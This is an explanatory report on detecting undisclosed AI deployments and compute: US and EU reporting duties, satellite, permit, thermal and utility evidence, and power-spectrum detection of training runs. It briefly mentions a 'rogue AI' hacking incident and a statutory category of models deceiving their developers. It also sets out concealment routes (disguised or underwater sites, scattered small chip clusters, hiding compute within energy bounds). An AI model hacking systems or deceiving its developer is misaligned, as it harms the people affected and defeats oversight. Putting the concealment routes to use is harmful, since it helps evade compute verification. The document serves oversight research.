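# Detecting unreported AI deployments and capability changes without the developer's cooperation

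## What developers must report and what can go unreported

An unreported AI deployment is the use of an AI model, inside or outside the company that developed it, that the company has not disclosed to the public or the relevant authority. Outsiders have to detect these deployments without the developer's help, using satellite photographs, electricity records, chip sales, the answers a public service returns, or what employees are willing to tell them. These outsiders include regulators, researchers, journalists, and customers who want to know which model they are paying for. The law on reporting is new. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law to require developers of the largest models to report on them, took effect on 1 January 2026.

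### Three kinds of non-disclosure

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers use computing power on it at two stages. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

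A developer may not disclose the computing itself. It may have an unannounced data centre, or it may be running a new, undisclosed training job in a publicly known one.

A developer may also keep quiet about who is using a model. The users may be its own staff, who often work with a model before the public has heard of it (internal deployment). They may also be a few selected customers, or the customers of another firm that sells a product built on the model under its own brand.

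Lastly, a developer may change a model already in service without telling anyone. Most business customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider serves the model at an address called an endpoint, and can replace what runs there without changing the address or the model's name. Sometimes only the wording of the answers changes. A capability change, which is a rise or fall in what the system can do, is more serious.

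Some APIs return log probabilities, which can reveal model changes that the text of the answers doesn't show. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The log probability is the logarithm of that probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 as the next word, the log probability is about −0.020. If an update lowers the probability to 0.96, the log probability becomes about −0.041. The answer is "Paris" both times, but someone who records the log probability can see that it changed.

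### The duties as of December 2026

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, has the full definitions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats them almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

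New York's law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026 that applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Articles from 2025 therefore describe the version the legislature has since repealed.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and developers who put such a model on the EU market have extra duties. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them.

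| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Act in force for general-purpose models; code voluntary |
| Training run | No report | No report on the run; a statement of ownership and contacts to the Department of Financial Services | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of its becoming known that it will |
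| New or changed model | Public transparency report, no later than deployment of a new or "substantially modified" model | Same | Code signatories: a model report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by release |
| Internal use | Large developers: summary of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Large developers: summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule that the office accepts | No separate periodic report |
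| Serious incident | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk to life | Same office within 72 hours; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk to life | AI Office without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days according to the harm |

Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law on the same pattern and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large developers, which neither California nor New York does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same movement.

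Congress could still pre-empt the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Justice Department also has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). In October AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed all three laws as enacted, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advised California on how to carry out SB 53. Even without pre-emption, California may designate an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and a developer that chooses to follow it need not file with the state. New York would allow the same but require a copy.

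California is moving towards stricter rules. An executive order of 18 September 2026 asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting. Two months later, the state released what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. By Moses's count, SB 53 is currently the only California law that binds the laboratories. Two newer statutes deal with auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

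### Why unreported often means lawful

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that gives a new model only to its own engineers, however many and for however long, therefore does not have to produce a transparency report. A large company must still send the state periodic summaries of its risk assessments, but these are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Late amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, according to the analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The exclusion of internal use is disputed. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

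A selected customer outside the company is a third party, even if there is only one. The statutes make an exception when the outsider has the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and it is arguable whether a pilot programme with a friendly company qualifies. SB 53 does not require a firm that builds someone else's model into its own product to tell its users whose model they are talking to.

Developers have even more discretion over reporting changes to a model already in service. The duty to publish covers a "substantially modified" model, and SB 53 has each large developer describe in its published safety framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough. That description is the first thing to check for anyone who suspects a silent update, because the developer can lawfully leave unreported any update that falls below its own standard. The same is true of any change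 to a model under the 10^26 threshold.

California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single event), or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophic harm. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer and injures nobody can fall outside this definition. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident of 2026, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls that a mistake. Having no duty to report an incident does not always protect a developer from legal action. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, and *It’s the Golden State,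 not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

An investigator therefore has to establish a fact, for instance that a company's staff are using a model it has never mentioned, and separately that some law required the company to disclose it. The legal question depends on the model's training computation, the company's revenue and the meaning of "deploy". Good evidence of the fact may not show a violation if, for example, the company's revenue last year was $400 million, too low for the duty to apply. Because filings are confidential, a journalist who finds an undisclosed internal model can report that the company has not told the public, but only the company and the Office of Emergency Services know whether the company reported it to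 the office.

A false statement is more useful to an investigator than an omission. California and New York both forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbid large developers to make them about compliance with their own frameworks, with an exception for good faith. An attorney general may therefore be able to use a measurement that contradicts a published document, but may not be able to use a gap in the documents. Redactions also deserve attention because a developer that redacts part of a published report must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

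Outside evidence matters all the more because the state does little routine checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but the text of the statute supports it on this point. The legislature seems to have seen part of the problem. It told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and, in doing so, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. That is hard at present because nobody outside a company can directly measure how many operations a training run used.

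### Whose help each method needs

Some detection methods need no one's permission. Anyone can buy a satellite image of a building site, or query a public API and record the responses. This evidence is quick to get and easy for others to reproduce, but it is limited. For example, a satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant but little about the computation running inside.

Cooperation from third parties can reveal more. An electricity utility knows how much power a site draws, a cloud company knows who rents its machines, and a chip maker knows where it sent its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over many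 sites. But these third parties sell to the developer, and many will have promised it confidentiality. They may answer a regulator's letter but ignore a reporter's.

Insiders can report what outside monitoring can't detect, such as which unreleased model the staff use and how good it is. Whistleblower law protects some insiders. But each report is one person's account, and there may be no report if the few people who know are loyal to the developer.

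A court or regulator can order the developer or its suppliers to hand over records, which produces stronger evidence than any other method discussed here. But these legal powers have conditions, and an official usually needs some ground for suspicion before using them. The cheaper methods can provide it.

Detection without the developer's cooperation differs from verification by agreement, in which the developer or its government accepts checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks, including monitoring devices on AI chips. With this access, an inspector could test whether a declared computer was doing the declared work. The study classes satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements.

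### Detection rates and false alarms

Evaluating a test requires two figures. The detection rate is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. A test with an excellent detection rate can still be useless, usually because running it repeatedly produces too many false alarms.

A researcher who checks an endpoint every five minutes for signs that the provider has changed the model runs 288 checks a day. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the model never changes, the researcher should expect 288 × 0.01 = 2.88 alarms a day, or about 86 in a 30-day month. The chance of a day with no alarms is 0.99^288, or about 6%. If the provider changes the model once that month and the test catches it on the first check after the change, the researcher will have about 87 alarms, only one of them correct.

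Tightening the test to a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would reduce false alarms on the same schedule to less than one a month, though the stricter test would also miss more small changes. Another remedy is to count an alarm only when two windows in a row raise it. If errors were independent, this would also bring the rate to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and a test that catches 90% of real changes in one window would catch 81% in two. But errors often aren't independent. A busy hour at the provider can disturb a dozen windows together, in which case the second alarm adds very little evidence. Repeating the test the next day is more useful, because the busy hour will be over but a replaced model will usually still be in place.

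The same calculation applies to searches across many places instead of many moments. If an analyst screens 5,000 large warehouses, five of which are hidden data centres, using a method with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the analyst will flag about 54 buildings. Four or five of them will be data centres.

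## Finding data centres from satellite images and public records

*Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, is the fullest public account of how to find and measure an AI data centre from outside. It documents the group's open database of large AI sites. The work has four steps: find a candidate site, confirm that it is a data centre, follow its construction, and estimate its capacity from the equipment around it. Almost all the source material is free or for sale.

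### Finding a candidate site

The search usually begins with written sources. Epoch AI's staff learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial directories and social media posts. Grid operators also announce large new customers, many of them data centres. Staff can also find sites while looking for others, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites near a Meta data centre they were looking for in New Albany, Ohio.

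A report may name only the county where a data centre is located. After reading of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff scanned satellite images of the county until they found long buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The design matched that of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognise.

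Searching without a lead is much less promising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rates images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look generic and recent sharp images are expensive. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a county of 2,000 square kilometres would cost about $30,000 at the lowest price. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten metres across, so they show cleared land and new roofs but not cooling fans.

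Permit records often give the exact address. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner. The owner may appear under an unfamiliar name, as in utility filings for Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which use the name Laidley LLC.

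Directories of data centres need checking because an address can point to the wrong building on a campus. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) matched vendors' address lists to building outlines and then examined aerial photographs of each location, although a photograph can be older than the building.

### Confirming that it is a data centre

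Three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators stand in a regular row beside the building. They are narrower than the cooling units and have no fans on top.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually appears in the United States as a grey slab with metal frames, boxes and cables.

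A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. According to FAS, recognising these features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better. Counting the fans on each cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres per pixel.

In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, a data centre's substation may be indoors, and a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else. Images are also weak evidence that a data centre is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI sites from others, but the density of the cooling does help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where only two of the three zones have the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

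### Following construction

Satellite images taken over months can date the land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, and finally the cooling equipment and substations. It is hardest to tell when the computers start working. A turning fan can leave coloured fringes in a satellite image, because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI used these fringes to judge that Huawei's first building was operating by June 2025. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers, but no water vapour rose above them and a crane still stood over the roof. Epoch did not count it as operational until May, when its staff could see the fans turning and cars parked in front.

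Without such signs, the date is an inference. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which follows a Google campus in Nebraska, dates the first building's opening to April 2024, six months after workers finished the roof.

Images can also contradict a company's announcements. Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms this. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the site's "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and images from 28 May and 10 June show them still covering the foundations. The frame was only nearing completion in late August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

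In October 2024, Khazna promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later, it expected to complete the first phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better. Early announcements may be mainly publicity, so later ones are usually a better guide.

### Estimating capacity

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and from its floor area. Four formulas then lead from the cooling units to the chips:

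IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

IT power is the electrical power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch's staff assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking around the AI chips in a server. IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The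 last divisor is that chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

At Google's Omaha campus, for example, an image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit independently lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

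But 210.5 MW is the heat the towers can remove, not the power of the computers. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, here 1.2, so the first formula would give at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building. The gap may arise because a cooling tower's capacity varies a lot with operating conditions and operators install spare towers. The match with the permit supports the model's estimate of the towers but does not confirm the estimate of computing power.

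Estimating the number of chips from a building's power adds another source of error. If a 79 MW building held only H100s, which need about 1.275 kW each with their share of the server, it would have room for 79,000 ÷ (1.275 × 1.14), or about 54,000 chips. The Omaha buildings hold Google's own chips, and Epoch's staff infer which ones from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. They estimate that the first building has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s, the second 48,000 and the third, which opened around June 2026, 111,000, all on the same 79 MW. An investigator who estimates the power correctly but misjudges the chips by one generation could be wrong about computing capacity by a factor of two.

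The published error figures cover IT power only. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means a true value between about 71 and 140 MW. In the two cases where Epoch's staff obtained the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Against less direct reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch's staff adjusted the model using the same reference data.

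Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power. A mistake that produced a believable number would have been harder to catch, so a second source matters. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they compared six estimates.

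Backup generators can indicate a site's power, since operators often install enough to carry the whole site. The largest AI sites increasingly install fewer, however, so generator capacity can understate their power. Substations can also be used to estimate power. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had stated that one new substation would supply 150 MW. Later images show a third substation of roughly the same size, from which FAS inferred another 150 MW, matching the utility's own announcement. The utility later put the third substation's supply at 142 MW, within a few per cent of the estimate.

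Colossus also shows how permits and photographs can be used together. FAS reports that in 2024 xAI received permission for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate electricity on the site. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, for which a volunteer pilot flew over the site, maintained that xAI had no air permit at that time. On either account, xAI had more turbines than it had permission for. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones. An image from October 2025 shows 12. The photographs show how many turbines were on the site but not how many were running. Thermal images are more useful for that.

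### How much the method covers

The public record has grown quickly. In November 2025, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), its database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites with 44% of capacity. The estimated share for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

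The missing half is mostly absent because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States, not because the sites are hidden. But the database can't be used to show that a company has no data centres beyond those listed. It also can't establish who uses the chips at a listed site, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies on terms that are often secret.

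Smaller data centres are much harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it is detectable because it needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building is conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and uses air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

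The main empirical evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that better tools, or an intelligence agency's, might find smaller sites. The four misses show that the classifier struggles with small sites, but not where between 3 and 10 MW it starts to fail. The detection rate also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a wide search, where they vastly outnumber data centres.

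The threshold's power and computing figures are also diverging, because 10 MW equals 10,000 H100-equivalents only for hardware about as efficient as the H100. At the density of Omaha's third building, 10 MW of IT power would support about 14,000 H100-equivalents, and at the density Epoch AI projects for a fifth building in 2028, it would support about 51,000. Satellite detection depends on heat, so the amount of computing that fits below the limit increases with every generation of chips.

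### Concealment

Some data centre designs lack obvious outdoor cooling fans, the main feature that analysts look for, even though they aren't meant to hide anything. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. The substation, generators and permits can still reveal such a site, but investigators can't use the fans to estimate its capacity. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

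*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares ways a government might hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. It rates a site disguised as an ordinary industrial building as the easiest to build, because its deliveries and staff would attract no attention. A site in a mine or excavated cavity is harder to build but still allows normal maintenance. A site on the seabed is by far the hardest. Monitors could follow the few ships able to lay its power cable, perhaps 20 to 30 worldwide, and the constant repairs that large training runs need would be difficult underwater. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

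Governments already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, as Scher and Thiergart note, but journalists have nothing comparable. Private investigators can use archived satellite images. Sentinel-2 has photographed most land every few days since 2017, so if an operator disguises a building after construction, earlier images still show what it looked like. A company competing for customers also has less reason than a government to accept the extra cost and delay of an unusual site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They consider this range highly uncertain.

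Scattering the chips over many small sites weakens satellite detection more than any disguise. Training normally takes place in one building because the chips exchange updates constantly, but newer methods let separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considered groups as small as 16 H100s. Each group would draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as about 20 American homes, and no satellite could distinguish it from a small business. In Parshall's simulations, splitting the work required little extra computation unless the groups were numerous, short of memory and poorly connected.

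Parshall also estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations, spread over two years, needs about 20,000 H100s. In one place they would draw 32 MW, well within what satellites can detect. Split into groups of 16, they would need at least 1,250 sites, each with its own premises and power supply. That would remove the satellite evidence but create more utility records and potential witnesses. Decentralised training is also unproven at this scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes decentralised training of models with up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and warns that if the technique keeps scaling, the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

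Smaller runs may escape satellite detection even at a single site. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would need a tenth as many chips, or about 2,000 H100s running for two years. They would draw about 3 MW, which is below the 10 MW limit. Few developers would wait two years for a model, though, and finishing in three months would take about 16,000 chips drawing 26 MW, well above the limit.

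### Legal basis

A satellite operator does not need a country's consent to photograph it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to use, and the UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing do not require consent. They entitle the photographed state to data about its territory on non-discriminatory terms and at a reasonable cost, and forbid remote sensing that harms its legitimate rights and interests. The principles are not a treaty. They also define remote sensing as serving natural resource management, land use and environmental protection, so a government that objected to a search for its data centres could argue that they don't apply.

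National law governs imaging satellites. In the United States, a private operator needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Under rules from 2020, the fewest conditions apply to systems that produce only images already available from unlicensed sources, such as foreign companies. The government can order operators to limit collection or sales for national security reasons, and a 1996 statute restricts the resolution of US commercial images of Israel. Buyers need no licence, but the sales contract may restrict republishing the images.

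The leading American case on aerial photography is *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). After Dow refused a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency, without seeking a warrant, hired a commercial photographer to fly over it with a mapping camera. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The majority stressed that the camera was conventional, and suggested that the government might need a warrant to use equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites. Anyone can now buy satellite images, so that caveat probably no longer applies to ordinary commercial ones, but the Court has not ruled on the question.

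The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but private investigators have to consider other laws, including those on trade secrets. In *E. I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built methanol plant from the air, for a client the photographers would not name, could be an improper means of obtaining a trade secret under Texas law. Images of an unfinished data hall can show how the owner plans to arrange the racks, so the risk is greatest for a competitor who photographs a site before the roof goes on. A reporter who counts chillers outside a finished building runs much less risk. Drones face further limits, such as a Texas law restricting drone surveillance of private land, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2023.

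Public access to permits varies by jurisdiction. The US Clean Air Act makes permit applications public except for trade secrets, and companies cannot withhold emissions data as trade secrets. State public-records laws cover most building and planning files, but the Supreme Court ruled in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) that a state may limit this access to its own citizens. Tennessee, where Colossus is located, does so, and a researcher from elsewhere may need a local resident to make the request. In the European Union, a 2003 directive lets anyone request environmental information without giving a reason, and authorities may not cite commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions.

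## Reading a data centre's activity from heat and power

Photographs and permits can establish that a data centre exists and roughly how much computing it could hold, but they rarely show whether the computers are running and never show what they are running. Heat and electricity use can provide some of this information, because both rise and fall with the computers' workload. The available measurements range from satellite images that anyone can buy to readings that require access to the chips.

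| Measurement | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite image | Which parts of a site are giving off heat | None |
| Utility billing or interval records | The size of the load and its daily pattern | The utility's help, or a legal order |
| Fast meter on the supply line | A regular cycle typical of large training runs | The utility's help, or a legal order; the operator's consent if the line belongs to the site |
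| Current probe on one chip's power cable | Whether that chip is training, running inference or doing other work | Entry to the building and the server |
| Readings reported by the chip itself | The same | Control of the software that collects them, which the site's operator or a cloud company has |

### Thermal images

Unlike ordinary satellite photographs, which record reflected sunlight, thermal images record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. Free thermal images from the US Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so a single pixel can cover an entire row of chillers. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, has an image of a very large site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. It shows rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards separately, and the company could tell which parts of the site were active and which were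 dormant.

Such images would help date the opening of a new building and could show how many of the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site were running.

But the Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, and nothing in its heat distinguishes it from an AI data centre. SatVu's announcement is marketing and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Temperature is also hard to convert into power. Weather affects surface temperatures, and an evaporative cooling tower gives off most of its heat as water vapour, so its surfaces can stay close to air temperature under a heavy load. Thermal images are therefore more reliable for comparing a site with itself on different dates, or with an identical building next door, than for estimating power use.

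### Utility records

Utilities record how much electricity each customer uses, often hourly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a computing site would appear in these records as a high load that barely changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night.

Many other customers have flat loads too. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. At 1 MW the list also includes supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kW a computing site is one of millions of ordinary business customers.

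Comparing a site's power load with the size of its building rules out many other large electricity users. A compact 10 MW data centre draws about 5,000 watts per square metre, while the average American commercial building draws about 15. A supermarket or hospital could not come close to 5,000, but a cryptocurrency mine could.

Hourly records also give a weak hint about the type of AI work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a steady industrial load when measured by the hour, while inference load varies with user demand by time of day and day of the week. The hint is weak because a site could also have a flat load if it serves customers on several continents or processes large jobs overnight.

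It might seem that the total energy used would at least limit how much computing a site could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the limit is very loose. They measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found that one arithmetic operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the precision of the numbers. A dishonest operator could run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. The total would still look like an honest run that happened to be expensive. The most that the operator could hide is:

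Hidden operations = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose an inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit operations, which take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and that it took up 42% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion such operations a second. In one second the chip does 131 trillion declared operations, and the uncertainty about their energy use is 131 trillion × 1.09 picojoules, or about 143 joules. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead adds 41 joules. Hidden 8-bit operations take only 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion of them, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. This ratio can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

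This is a worst case, and the schedule the researchers managed to build hid at least 0.41 times capacity. An inspector who could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions could reduce the limit to 0.059, but only with the operator's cooperation. Without it, an electricity bill can't show that a site did only the computing its owner declared.

### Why training shows in the power supply

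The second-to-second pattern of power use is more informative than the total. Training consists of many iterations. In each one, every chip computes its share of the next update to the model, and then the chips exchange results. Power use is about 30% lower during the exchange than during the computation. Because the chips work in sync, the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

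*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this cycle with a meter on a site's power supply. A power spectrum shows how strongly the load fluctuates at each frequency, and a regular cycle appears in it as a narrow spike, or line. Inference produces no such line because a server handles many requests at once, each at a different stage, and constantly adds and drops them, which spreads its fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies.

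The spectral line from a real training run would shift in frequency, because every iteration waits for the slowest chip. One overheated processor or congested network link slows the entire run, sometimes by tens of per cent and for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a line at one fixed frequency then misses it.

The method follows the line as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each and computes a spectrum for each piece.
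2. Within each piece, it compares the strength at 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, with the typical strength in that piece. A change in the site's total power therefore doesn't register as a line.
3. It chooses one frequency in each piece so that together they form the strongest path through all 36. Each change of frequency from one piece to the next costs a penalty, which grows with the size of the jump.
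4. It averages the path's score and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

A drifting line scores highly because the path can bend to follow it with only small penalties. Inference also produces strong spots by chance, but at unrelated frequencies, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel the gain. Engineers developed this kind of tracker for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

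Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The tracker detected every five-minute window of training when the line drifted moderately and 96% of windows when it drifted the most. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98% of windows with a steady line but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A typical smart meter records one figure every 15 minutes, while the tracker needs at least 1,800 in that time, so a utility would need a faster instrument. Some utilities already have one. Mughees and colleagues report that Dominion Energy, which serves much of northern Virginia, traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second to a single data centre campus. Detecting that frequency takes more than 29 readings a second. This shows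 that a utility can locate an unusual load with its own instruments, though it doesn't show that the campus was training a model.

### How far to trust the simulations

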